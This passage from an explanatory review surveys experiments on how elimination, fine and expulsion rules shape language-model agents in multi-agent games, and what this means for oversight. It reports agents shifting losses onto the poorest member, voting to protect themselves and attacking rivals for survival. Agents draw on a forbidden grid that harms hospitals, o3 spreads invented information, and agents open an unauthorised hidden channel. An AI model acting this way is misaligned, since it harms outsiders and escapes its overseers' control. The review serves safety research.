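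These two versions differ in both timing and naming, so Rehm tested each factor separately in a follow-up. When the removal was immediate, approval was 15 percent if the preview gave only the number of agents removed and 9 percent if it gave the name. Delay therefore mattered much more than anonymity. Naming the future victim of a delayed removal lowered approval by 39 points if the victim was the voter and by 6 points if it was someone else.

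Self-protection can explain the results of both experiments. In Chen's game, when the rule names the poorest agent, the other two know they are safe, and the elimination happens if they do nothing. On Rehm's ballot, voters may learn from a name that they are the ones at risk, and the removal happens only if a majority approves it. If this is right, the danger of naming a victim depends on whether the members who learn that they are safe can let the loss happen by withholding contributions.

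A sentence about what the agents should value had an even larger effect. Under severe scarcity, agents approved their own removal 34 percent of the time without such a sentence, 91 percent with one about their duty to the community, and 2.5 percent with one telling them to act in their own interest. Chen's changes to the goal had smaller effects, but those were effects on how much agents contributed, and the agents weren't asked to approve a removal.

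Groups with extra resources had little need to choose a victim. Rehm gave groups in the harshest version a shared reserve of 100 units, which Chen's agents did not have. With this reserve, 27.5 percent of the groups reached the end without starvation, and almost no agents proposed removing a member.

Other experiments find that the text of a rule or prompt can change behaviour while the mechanics stay the same. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) let four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity, capped each request at 30, and showed the cap to only some agents. Among agents that needed less than 30 units, showing the cap raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 when agents were told to serve only their own side, and from 2 to 16 when they were told to maximise everyone's welfare. A short instruction to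 request only what the task needed eliminated these requests in both groups. These effects are small next to Chen's, and showing the cap, like naming the victim, gives agents new information.

Labels that don't describe a rule can also divide a group. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared groups of 9 to 25 agents with and without visible labels naming each agent's model family. It reports factions in all 24 experiments with labels and in none of the 12 without. The factions followed the labels even when the labels were false, and groups with labels succeeded less often. Chen's agents differed only in wealth, so that experiment can't show whether groups with several model families would choose victims by model family.

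### The cooperative reference

Chen also compares each population with simulated reference agents that are meant to cooperate. In every setting, the reference agents choose the stable plan that saves the most members and, among equally good plans, avoid sacrificing one member needlessly. At each decision, a reference agent has a 10 percent chance of contributing a random amount instead. The gap is a population's fatality minus the reference agents' fatality, so it is positive if the language models did worse. Chen's figures for gemini-3-pro imply the following fatality for the reference agents.

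| Rule | gemini-3-pro | Reference agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random elimination | 15.7% | 78.7% | −63.0 |
| Richest-eliminated | 9.3% | 25.5% | −16.2 |
| Vote-based elimination | 18.0% | 25.2% | −7.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 40.7% | 46.7% | −6.0 |
| Poorest-eliminated | 48.0% | 3.8% | +44.2 |

By this measure, gemini-3-pro did worse than the reference only under the poorest-eliminated rule. Under that rule, the gap was positive in all seven populations, from 11 to 67 points, and Chen treats this as evidence that the rule is hazardous for every model. Under random elimination, the gap was negative in all seven, from −38 to −70 points.

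Whether the gaps are positive or negative depends largely on the reference agents, which lose 4 percent of their members under one rule and 79 percent under random elimination. If they lost only 4 percent under random elimination, the gap under that rule would also be positive in every population, ranging from about 5 to 36 points.

The figure of 79 percent is also hard to reconcile with Chen's definition. Under random elimination, if the agents' planned contributions add up exactly to the threshold in the first round, an agent that contributes less makes the round fail and may be eliminated, so it does better to follow the plan. A stable plan that saves everyone therefore exists in all 228 settings, and the reference agents should choose it. If each agent has a 10 percent chance of error, all three follow the plan 73 percent of the time. They should therefore lose at most 27 percent of members,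 even if every error wiped out the whole group.

Chen reports that every gap keeps its sign even when the chance of error is zero. But reference agents that always carried out a plan to save everyone would lose nobody, so no language model could do better. The negative gaps suggest that the simulation doesn't follow the strategy the paper defines, at least under random elimination. The plain fatality figures don't depend on the reference, so they are the safer basis for comparing rules.

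### What else could explain the differences

All-or-nothing changes who bears the loss, but it also postpones the loss to the end and keeps everyone's wealth available until then. A group that is one unit short after the first round can add that unit in the second, whereas under any of the other rules it would already have lost a member. The low fatality of five populations may therefore come from having more chances to reach the threshold rather than from the threat to everyone. Testing a version that eliminates the whole group after the first failed round, or one that removes a single agent after the last round, would help separate these effects. Timing is a plausible cause because Rehm's voters reacted strongly to delay, although they were approving laws rather than deciding what to contribute.

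Chen's experiment doesn't test a rule that removes the lowest contributor or a penalty that grows with repeated offences, so it can't show whether agents respond better to individually triggered rules. In the experiments with people, the threat of exclusion raised contributions largely because members could avoid it by contributing.

The agents also couldn't communicate. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment with people, chat was the feature that best predicted the earnings of groups whose members could fine each other. Communication might help Chen's agents agree on how much each contributes, which would matter most in games where several of them waited for the others. It could also help two agents conspire against the third.

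Chen's results for individual settings are much less certain than the averages, because some settings have as few as four games per rule. The averages depend on the mix of settings, because Chen weights easy and hard thresholds equally. Larger groups might also behave differently, since one elimination in a group of three removes a third of its members and often a large part of its wealth.

The study is a single-author preprint, and developers have since released newer models. Chen notes that newer versions may behave differently and recommends repeating the tests whenever the model changes. Retesting matters because the two most capable populations were the ones that failed under all-or-nothing, though seven models from three companies are too few to show that capability was the cause.

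Chen describes supporting files that contain the settings for each game and the statistical scripts, and says they will also include the agents' reasoning from the naming test. No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment yet. Abdullah X cites it and borrows the idea of holding the agents fixed while changing the rules, but tests caps and restrictions on delegating work instead of rules about who bears a loss.

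## Language-model agents that fine, expel or outrank each other

Chen tested only group-triggered rules. Other experiments with language-model agents have tested fines, votes to expel a member, and removal of whoever contributed least. These penalties raised contributions among people, but so far they have worked less well among agents. Agents often fined the wrong members or nobody, and rarely voted anyone out. Few of the experiments include a comparison group without the penalty, so its effect is hard to measure.

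### Choosing a group with fines

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents decide whether to join a group with fines. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result among its members. In one group, members could then spend up to 20 extra tokens fining or rewarding one another. Each token spent on a fine took 3 from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1. The other group allowed neither. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed in full and 40 if nobody contributed.

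The table separates conventional models from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Type | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with fines | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
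| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The agents' explanations suggest why some reasoning models free-rode. Agents on o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff in the group without fines, which is correct for a selfish player with several partners. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed cited equilibrium strategies and free-riding far more often than agents in cooperative groups, who wrote more about the project's total earnings and about influencing others. A model that works out the dominant strategy may be more likely to play it. But free-riders could also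 have reasoned that everyone would earn more in a group that deterred free-riding. Instead, they tended to say they chose their group to avoid complexity.

The link between reasoning and free-riding is weaker than the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* implies. With o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, and at medium effort no agent free-rode. Two of the table's nine rows, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, each come from a single game. No two models in the table differ only in whether they reason, so training differences between developers could also explain the gap between reasoning models and the others. The runs date from early 2025, and the results may not hold for current models.

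The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fines, because agents chose their own group. Agents on GPT-4o nearly always joined the group with fines and never fined anyone. They may have contributed because they could be fined, or they may have been cooperative anyway. In the original version of this experiment (Gürerk et al., 2006), people contributed about as much as Llama-3.3-70B but relied mainly on fines, imposing 1.66 for every reward.

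Preferring rewards to fines saved tokens, because each token spent on a fine destroys four in total, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. At high effort, agents on o3-mini contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each per round, but fines reduced this to 37, less than they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone.

### Adding fines to the same game

Teo made a more direct comparison by running the same game with and without fines. Groups of four agents, running on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played ten rounds. The option to fine lowered the agents' final-round contributions at every model size, whereas in published experiments with people it raised them from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20.

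| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Whom agents fined more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

Part of the contrast with people comes from the games without fines. People's contributions usually decline over ten rounds, and fines prevent this. The agents' contributions stayed level or rose, so there was no decline to prevent. But they were still well short of 20 tokens, so fines could have raised them.

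Poor targeting explains some of the failure. At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more also received more fines, which removes the incentive to contribute. Revenge doesn't seem to be the reason. Being fined barely changed how likely an agent was to fine others in the next round, and at two of these three sizes the pattern appeared in the first round, before any agent had been fined. But poor targeting can't be the whole explanation, because agents running the largest model did fine low contributors and contributions still didn't rise.

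Agents may also not have been told that others could fine them. Teo's appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt exactly, and none of its contribution prompts mentions fines. The history in those prompts lists only contributions and earnings. If agents received the same prompts in the games with fines, the threat of a fine couldn't have led them to contribute, and a fined agent might have seen its earnings fall with no explanation.

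The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. Teo described the same fine to different groups as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions averaged 10.7 tokens under "punishment" and 5.9 under "points", a larger gap than any in the table. The direction was fairly consistent, with lower contributions under fines in 15 of the 16 combinations of model size and wording, although Teo gives no margins of error for these differences. Teo also counted any answer that the software couldn't read as a decision to fine nobody, so agents may have intended more fines than they imposed.

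### Rules from agents and from an optimiser

Agents might use fines better under a rule that tells them whom to fine. Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared two ways of producing such rules for groups of six agents on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In one, the agents started without rules and voted every ten rounds on rule changes, with each agent allowed to propose up to two. In the other, an outside optimiser wrote the rules before play. It used a language model to revise them repeatedly, tested each version in simulated games and kept those that scored well. A comparison group had no rules.

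One of their tests was a 40-round public goods game in which six agents each received 10 tokens per round. Agents could fine one another, again paying 1 token for every 3 they took away. The game also eliminated the poorest agent every ten rounds, so four of the six would be eliminated by the end. Like Chen's poorest-eliminated rule, this elimination rule discouraged cooperation.

The optimiser produced three rules. Every agent should contribute all 10 tokens, announce that it will do so, and spend one token on fining anyone who gave less in the previous round. If the other five agents all followed the fining rule, a free-rider would gain 7.5 tokens by contributing nothing but lose 15 to fines.

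Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier but kept the optimiser's rules the same. Contributing raises the group's total at a multiplier of 1.5, leaves it unchanged at 1 and lowers it at 0.75. The table converts their productivity scores into average tokens per agent, including tokens that eliminated agents had earned before they left.

| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Optimiser's rules | If all contributed everything | If nobody contributed |
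|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 284 | 338 | 444 | 450 | 300 |
| 1 | 261 | 292 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 251 | 263 | 226 | 225 | 300 |

At a multiplier of 1.5, agents under the optimiser's rules contributed almost everything. They did the same at 0.75, where they would have been a third richer if nobody had contributed. Agents that wrote their own rules did better at 0.75 because they could see the multiplier and adapt.

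The experiment doesn't show that the fining rule caused this cooperation. Nobody has to impose a fine when everyone contributes, and the agents may have contributed 10 tokens because they were instructed to. Repeating the experiment without the fining rule would test whether the rule made a difference.

The groups without rules seem to have used fines and been worse off for it. At a multiplier of 1, contributions can't change a group's total wealth, yet these groups ended with 13 percent less than groups under the optimiser's rules, most likely because of fines. Niranjani and colleagues report that no agent spent anything on fines in these games, but their overall scores are also slightly lower than they would be if that were true. An agent could have a selfish reason to fine a contributor, because the game eliminates the poorest agents and a fine takes three times as much from the target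 as it costs the sender.

In 30 runs across three games, Niranjani and colleagues found that 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties, such as a cut in the offender's share. These groups left the punishing to an administrator, perhaps expecting one to exist because an "Overseer" was already eliminating agents. No group wrote a rule telling members to pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues emphasise this and infer that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members, but the penalties in 29 groups suggest otherwise.

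The comparison also favoured the optimiser. Its instructions explained that free-riding benefits the individual and that full contribution is best for the group, and they listed the cost and effect of a fine. The prompts for proposing and voting on rules contained no such explanation. Only the public goods game had an action for fining, so the other 20 runs provide little evidence about whether agents would choose fining.

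Nobody enforced the penalties that agents wrote, so each agent read the rules and decided whether to comply. Agents with their own rules still ended up richer than agents without any. At a multiplier of 1, the gain can't have come from higher contributions, so the rules probably helped partly by reducing the fines.

### Expelling a member by vote

In Rehm's fishery, software carries out every law that the agents pass. Expulsion serves a different purpose there than in the experiments with people. Removing a member saves the group seven fish per round, whether or not that member overfished, so the experiment tests whether agents will vote someone out to save the rest. It does not test whether the threat of expulsion deters free-riding.

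Rehm first compared groups that could pass laws with groups that could only talk. Each figure covers 40 groups, five for each of eight models.

| Fishery | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Not enough for five | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference was statistically significant only before correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Under scarcity, laws made almost no difference.

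Agents passed 35 percent of proposed catch limits and 23 percent of proposals to support poorer members, but almost no laws that named someone for removal. They more often passed laws whose removal clause would take effect only later, so the preview showed no victim. In the harshest fishery and two variants of it that also held votes, 34 percent of these delayed-removal laws passed, compared with 6 percent of laws with a named victim.

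These were different laws, so the difference might have come from their other contents. Rehm ruled that out by replaying a single law. Approval was 8 percent when the removal was immediate and the victim was named, and 55 percent when the removal was delayed and the victim was unnamed. When Rehm kept the delay but added a sentence naming the future victim, approval was 33 percent.

Rehm also tested a harmless version of the law, which raised the selected agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. Immediate removal received 52 points less support than its harmless version, while delayed removal received only 8 points less. In the harshest fishery, agents supported delayed removal about as much as its harmless version.

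The delayed version still had higher approval than the immediate one when Rehm showed voters the law's full code instead of the one-sentence summary. Of the voters who saw the full code of the delayed version, 80 percent mentioned the removal in their reasons. Approval fell from 74 to 35 percent for the delayed version and from 12 to 4 percent for the immediate one. Preferring a delayed removal may also be reasonable, because conditions might improve before it takes effect or the group might find another solution.

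The models varied widely. In the delayed version, every Claude Haiku 4.5 voter that mentioned the removal also approved it, while GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned it in 95 percent of its reasons and never approved it.

Agents were also much less willing to be expelled than to expel someone else. Some wrote general rules for whom to expel and found out whom the rule would select only when they saw the preview. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposal 85 percent of the time when it selected another member and 3 percent of the time when it selected the proposer. Agents on seven of the eight models favoured themselves in this way.

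### What helped when there wasn't enough

Rehm tried three changes in the harshest fishery, again with 40 groups each.

| Change | No starvation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | Agents voted down nearly all expulsions |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | All 11 successful groups removed members |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% | Every proposed expulsion took effect |
| Shared reserve of 100 units | 27.5% | Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members |

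Extended reasoning led agents to propose more expulsions and approve a larger share of them. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, some reasoning models free-rode. The two results are compatible, because reasoning can help an agent find a law that saves the group in one game and recognize that it gains by free-riding in another.

Letting one agent pass laws without a vote helped less than extended reasoning did, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Groups with a single lawmaker passed about three laws per game, compared with almost eleven in groups with extended reasoning. Agents' reluctance to approve expulsions was therefore not the only obstacle.

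Timing may also have mattered. All seven groups that first removed a member by round 2 finished without starvation, but only one of the six that waited until round 6 or later did. Removing a member saves seven fish in every remaining round, so earlier removals save more. However, the number of groups is very small, and those that acted early may have been better managed in other ways.

The reserve largely replaced expulsion, and it was big enough to save everyone. Even at its lowest point, the fishery falls only 7 fish per round short of what five agents need, so covering the gap in all 12 rounds would take 84 of the reserve's 100 units. Nearly three quarters of these groups still failed, because the reserve helped only if agents also passed laws to share it and avoided overfishing.

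### Procedure and framing

Rehm also added single sentences to the ballot on another removal law. Telling voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered approval for removing another member by 28 points, while telling them that the removed member would not survive lowered it by only 10.

Rehm concludes that procedure deterred the agents more than a peer's possible death. But the law on the ballot met none of the three requirements, so the agents may have rejected it because they were applying the stated rule. The sentence about death may have added little, because voters already knew that removal was permanent and members needed fish to survive.

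Adding a sentence to the ballot about what to value mainly changed agents' willingness to accept their own removal. A reminder of their duty to the community made agents 36 points more willing to accept their own removal but only 6 points more willing to remove another member. An instruction to act in their own interest made them 14 points less willing to accept their own removal and 13 points more willing to remove another member. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 percent of ballots regardless of which sentence was included, so a stated concern is of little use in predicting an agent's vote.

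### Removing the lowest contributor

Eliminating the lowest-ranked agent needs no vote, but it gives agents a reason to hold one another back. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) studied six agents in two teams that gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the game eliminated the agent that had delivered the least so far. Agents could steal from one another, with a 40 percent chance of success, or attack, with a 25 percent chance of killing the target.

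The researchers gave the agents one of four sets of written rules and ran ten games with each. The first set required agents to sabotage the other team and hoard materials, and the second required them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third set from a description of the game, and an optimiser similar to Niranjani and colleagues' produced the fourth.

| Rules given to the agents | Project progress | Attacks and thefts, share of actions | Messages and gifts, share of actions | Agents left at the end |
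|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 33.6% | 10% | 0 of 6 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 0% | 62% | 2 of 6 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 0.6% | 55% | 2 of 6 |
| Found by the optimiser | 91% | 0% | 1% | 2 of 6 |

In every game, agents could be eliminated for delivering too little, so the experiment can't show whether this threat made them contribute more. The threat clearly wasn't enough by itself, since agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest still spent most of their actions on messages and gifts. The optimiser's most important rule was for agents to deliver materials as soon as they had them.

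The progress figures are hard to reconcile with the stated rules. The two projects need 300 units in total, and an agent gathers one unit per turn. One agent leaves every ten turns, so the members have only 180 turns in total, too few to gather what a score of 91 percent requires. The scores may still rank the four sets of rules correctly, but they probably don't measure progress the way the paper describes.

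Agents did not often harm rivals unless their instructions told them to. The rules from Claude 4.5 Opus allowed attacks and thefts when absolutely necessary, but agents almost never used that permission. All four sets of rules addressed aggression, so the results don't show what agents would do under the elimination rule alone.

Niranjani and colleagues ran a longer version of this game that included groups without rules. Those groups committed 27 attacks and thefts in ten games. Eight of the games had at least one, and the worst had nine. Groups that wrote their own rules committed 16, half of them in a single game, and groups under the optimiser's rules committed none. Some agents therefore attacked or stole without being told to, but elimination by rank didn't produce constant fighting.

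Killing a rival is also a poor way to survive under this rule. In the 40-turn game, the rule eliminates four agents whatever happens, so the top two of six survive. If an attack kills one agent, only one of the other five survives. Theft makes more sense because it can move the thief up the ranking. The low number of attacks may therefore reflect these incentives as much as any restraint.

In both versions, the rule eliminated agents on a fixed schedule, however much everyone contributed. In the longer game, no agent survived to the end under any set of rules. Croson and colleagues' rule for people exempted ties, so a group could avoid the penalty by cooperating. Testing agents under a rule with that exemption would show more clearly whether they respond to the threat.

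### Graduated penalties

No experiment yet seems to compare escalating penalties with flat ones among language-model agents. The closest evidence is that agents sometimes write escalating penalties themselves. In a trading game run by Niranjani and colleagues, one group adopted a rule for members who missed their goals. The first miss would bring a warning. After two in a row, the member would lose a tenth of its share in the next round and go on an improvement plan. After three, it could be eliminated if its average over five rounds was also too low. Nobody enforced the rule, so the game doesn't show whether it would have improved anyone's behaviour.

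Agents can also design an escalating rule badly. In the building game, one group's rules would have cut a member's share by 5 percent for contributing too little, but given a member penalized twice in a row a one-time increase of 7 percent to help it recover. Members who fell short could also claim part of a pool worth 12 percent of the group's resources. If anyone had enforced these rules, a persistent free-rider could have gained more than it lost. The group still had the highest score of the ten that wrote their own rules for that game.

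A graduated penalty can work only if agents change their behaviour after a light penalty or foresee a heavier one. Teo's results raise doubts about both. The agents showed little sign of adjusting their strategy during a game, and even the largest model usually kept contributing when the prompt announced the final round, although a player that looked ahead would have stopped. Larger models may do better, since Teo notes that more capable models in another study stopped cooperating in the last round.

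The group also has to recognise repeat offenders. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new identifiers in every round, so members couldn't keep a record of one another's violations. Rehm's fishery would be better suited to testing escalating fines, because agents keep their identities and software applies the laws in every round. Researchers could set a flat fine for overfishing in some groups and an escalating fine in otherwise identical ones, then compare how often members reoffend.

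## What consequence rules mean for the safety of multi-agent systems

Companies increasingly assign several agents to one task. One agent might plan a piece of software, another write it and a third check it. If the task fails, the program that coordinates them has to respond somehow, and that response is a consequence rule even if nobody thought of it as one.

### Consequences in deployed systems

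Chen lists five common responses to failure: retrying the task, reassigning it, throttling an agent, cutting a budget and shutting an agent down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes similar controls. The table matches these responses to the penalties in the experiments.

| Response | What happens | Closest penalty in the experiments |
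|---|---|---|
| Retry or rollback | The system returns to a saved state and tries again | Everyone loses the work done since then |
| Reassignment | Another agent takes over the task | Exclusion from one task |
| Throttling | The agent can use tools or services less often | A fine |
| Smaller budget | The agent has less money or computing time to spend | A fine |
| Revoked access or shutdown | The agent loses its tools or stops running | Exclusion or elimination |

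Most of these responses are useful even if they don't influence any agent's choices. A rollback, for example, undoes damage whether or not the agents know about it. A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent knows about the rule and the penalty interferes with something the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that restarts without its memory can't learn from an earlier shutdown.

Reid and colleagues describe a real case of elimination in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and four agents spent four days searching for it. The operator banned o3 for its own conduct after it had spread false information for months, but Reid and colleagues don't report whether the ban changed how the other agents behaved.

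Neither they nor Chen describe a deployed system in which a consequence rule changed agents' behavior, so the evidence that such rules are hazardous comes from simulations.

### Loss shifted onto a weak member

Suppose three agents have separate computing budgets, and the coordinating program stops the one with the least budget left whenever the group misses a deadline. This is the poorest-eliminated rule. The agent it stops can do the least additional work, but it may have little budget left because it spent the most on the shared task. In Chen's games, this rule often eliminated the poorest agent, whichever model the agents ran on.

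The consequence rule can also be a security weakness. Chen points out that whoever configures a system sets this rule and could choose one that leads capable agents to shift losses onto a particular target. An intruder might be able to do the same by editing a single sentence. Chen therefore argues that human overseers should review consequence rules as well as the agents.

Penalizing only the agent at fault would avoid this, but operators can't always identify that agent. According to Reid and colleagues, the logs may be incomplete, the decisive mistake may be hard to find in complete logs, or the harm may come from several actions that were each reasonable. In the last case, no individual penalty would be fair.

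The agent that delivers a bad result may have inherited the mistake from an earlier agent. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, so penalizing the executor for the final result would often punish the wrong agent.

Reid and colleagues recommend logging every agent's actions and giving each running copy its own lasting identifier. A graduated penalty would need both, because it depends on an agent's record. But Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that operators can copy or replace agents, which makes sanctions harder to enforce. Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that run the agents accountable instead.

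### Harm to rivals

If a rule ranks agents against one another, an agent can protect itself by worsening a rival's position instead of contributing. Some of Chen's agents tried to leave another agent as the richest, and some agents in Niranjani and colleagues' building game attacked or stole from rivals.

Agents may attack even without a ranking if attacking gains them resources. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where they needed energy to stay alive. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt described these actions but set no goal. In simulations of 1,000 steps with a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini did not.

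In these experiments, agents could choose attacking or stealing from the available actions. Agents in an office system rarely have such a command, so they would have to harm rivals in other ways, such as withholding information or using up a shared allowance. The simulations don't show how often agents would do this.

### Harmful acts when an agent's survival is at stake

Masumori and Ikegami also tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. An agent used 1 unit per step if it stayed still and 2 if it moved, so killing the other agent could only postpone death. In a second version, they added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

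| Model | Attack rate, standard prompt | Attack rate, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Some models helped instead. Claude-3.5-Haiku shared energy in 83.3 percent of the standard trials and in all of the trials described as a game.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when told the situation was a game. But being told this might also have led the model to continue a friendlier kind of story. The result is also uncertain. The published averages and spreads fit only six observations for each model and prompt, which would mean that GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If those observations were independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8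 percent of the time. The paper's text also contradicts its published figures for Gemini-2.5-Flash, describing that model as peaceful only under the standard prompt.

Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about every elimination experiment. Agents in these experiments read a description of an artificial world, and a small change to that description may matter as much as the rule under study. An attack rate or fatality rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and we can't assume it would be the same in a real workplace. We also can't assume that laboratory results exaggerate the danger, because GPT-4o was less aggressive when the situation was presented as a game.

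Comparing rules under the same wording is safer, but the wording could still affect one rule more than another. Chen's test of neutral language didn't vary whether agents thought they were playing a game. Researchers could repeat each comparison with one prompt that calls the task a game and another that calls it ordinary work.

Masumori and Ikegami then tested whether agents would risk death to complete an assigned task. They told agents to collect treasure to the north. In one version the path was safe, and in the other it crossed poison that the prompt described as lethal. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro complied every time in both versions.

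An agent could have refused to enter the poison because it expected to die before completing the task, so refusal doesn't necessarily show a survival instinct. Agents that always complied advanced only about half as far in the poisoned version as in the safe one, probably because many died on the way.

Survival can also conflict with the interests of people outside the group. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) had four agents running on the same model try to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. The agents could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units from a forbidden grid. The researchers warned them in the prompt that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that using it would directly harm people. Even in the harshest version, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery.

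The 11 models differed widely in how often they used the forbidden grid. Claude-3.5-Haiku almost never used it. Groups of Qwen-2.5-72B agents used it an average of 31.3 times per game when power was scarce and 19.7 times when every agent started with enough to survive, so scarcity made that model's behaviour worse but didn't cause most of it. The violation rate changed significantly with scarcity in five of the 11 models.

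Mohammadi and Yavari also tested a consequence that took nothing from the agents. After an agent used the forbidden grid, the software sent it a message describing guilt and a desire to make amends. After the agent helped others, the message described satisfaction. These messages reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's violations under scarcity from 31.3 to 6.9 per game, while putting similar instructions in the prompt from the start reduced them only to 20.8. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the two methods worked almost equally well, with 8.2 and 8.5 violations respectively.

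None of these results show that threatening a model makes it work better. In the treasure task, the danger came from doing the task rather than from failing at it. Mohammadi and Yavari measured violations, cooperation and survival, not work quality. A direct test would give the same agents the same job with and without a warning that failure meant shutdown, then compare the quality of their work.

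### How Chen would certify a rule

Because the safest rule varies with the model and the setting, Chen recommends testing candidate rules in each new system:

1. **Measure the context.** The developer records how unequal the agents' resources are, what share of the total the task needs, and whether the richest agent could complete it alone.
2. **Fix the model.** The trials must use the exact version that will run in the real system.
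3. **Describe each candidate rule.** The developer notes how sharply it concentrates the loss, whether it names a target, and whether the loss falls on richer or poorer agents.
4. **Run trials under each rule.** The developer records how often the group collapses, how often it exploits a member and how many agents survive. Chen also compares the agents with simulated cooperative ones.
5. **Reject unsafe rules.** A rule fails if collapse or exploitation exceeds a stated limit, or if too few agents survive. It also fails if behaviour is likely to drift more over repeated use than the monitoring plan allows.
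6. **Monitor the system and repeat the tests.** The developer watches for losses that keep falling on the same type of agent, and tests again after any change to the model, prompt, resources, coordinating program or rule.

Chen counts a case as exploitation if the rule eliminates an agent because of its wealth rank while the others still have enough to complete the task. The procedure leaves the numerical limits to the developer.

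In this invented example, three agents have budgets of 2, 4 and 6, and their task needs 9, which is 75 percent of their combined budget. No agent can complete it alone, but the two richer agents can complete it without the poorest. The developer allows collapse, meaning the loss of all three agents, in at most 5 percent of trials and exploitation in at most 10 percent. The developer also requires an average of at least 2.7 survivors. The results below are also invented and represent 500 trials per rule.

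| Rule | Collapse | Exploitation | Average survivors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 8% | 0% | 2.76 | Reject: too many collapses |
| Random elimination | 2% | 0% | 2.82 | Certify |
| Poorest-eliminated | 2% | 30% | 2.64 | Reject: too much exploitation and too few survivors |

Random elimination passes even though it removes one agent in 12 percent of trials. Those losses don't count as exploitation because the eliminated agent is chosen by lottery, regardless of wealth. A developer who considers them unacceptable would need a stricter survival requirement.

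The decision doesn't use the comparison with simulated cooperative agents, so the apparent error in Chen's reference figures wouldn't affect it. The number of trials matters much more. Chen's main experiment ran as few as four games per rule in each setting. If none of four games collapsed, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, a developer would need at least 59 trials without a collapse.

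### What certification can't cover

Chen lists several things that can invalidate a certificate, including hidden communication, collusion and differences between the trials and the real system. Törnberg describes a case of hidden communication from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Trials with isolated agents would have been of little use for predicting how that group would behave.

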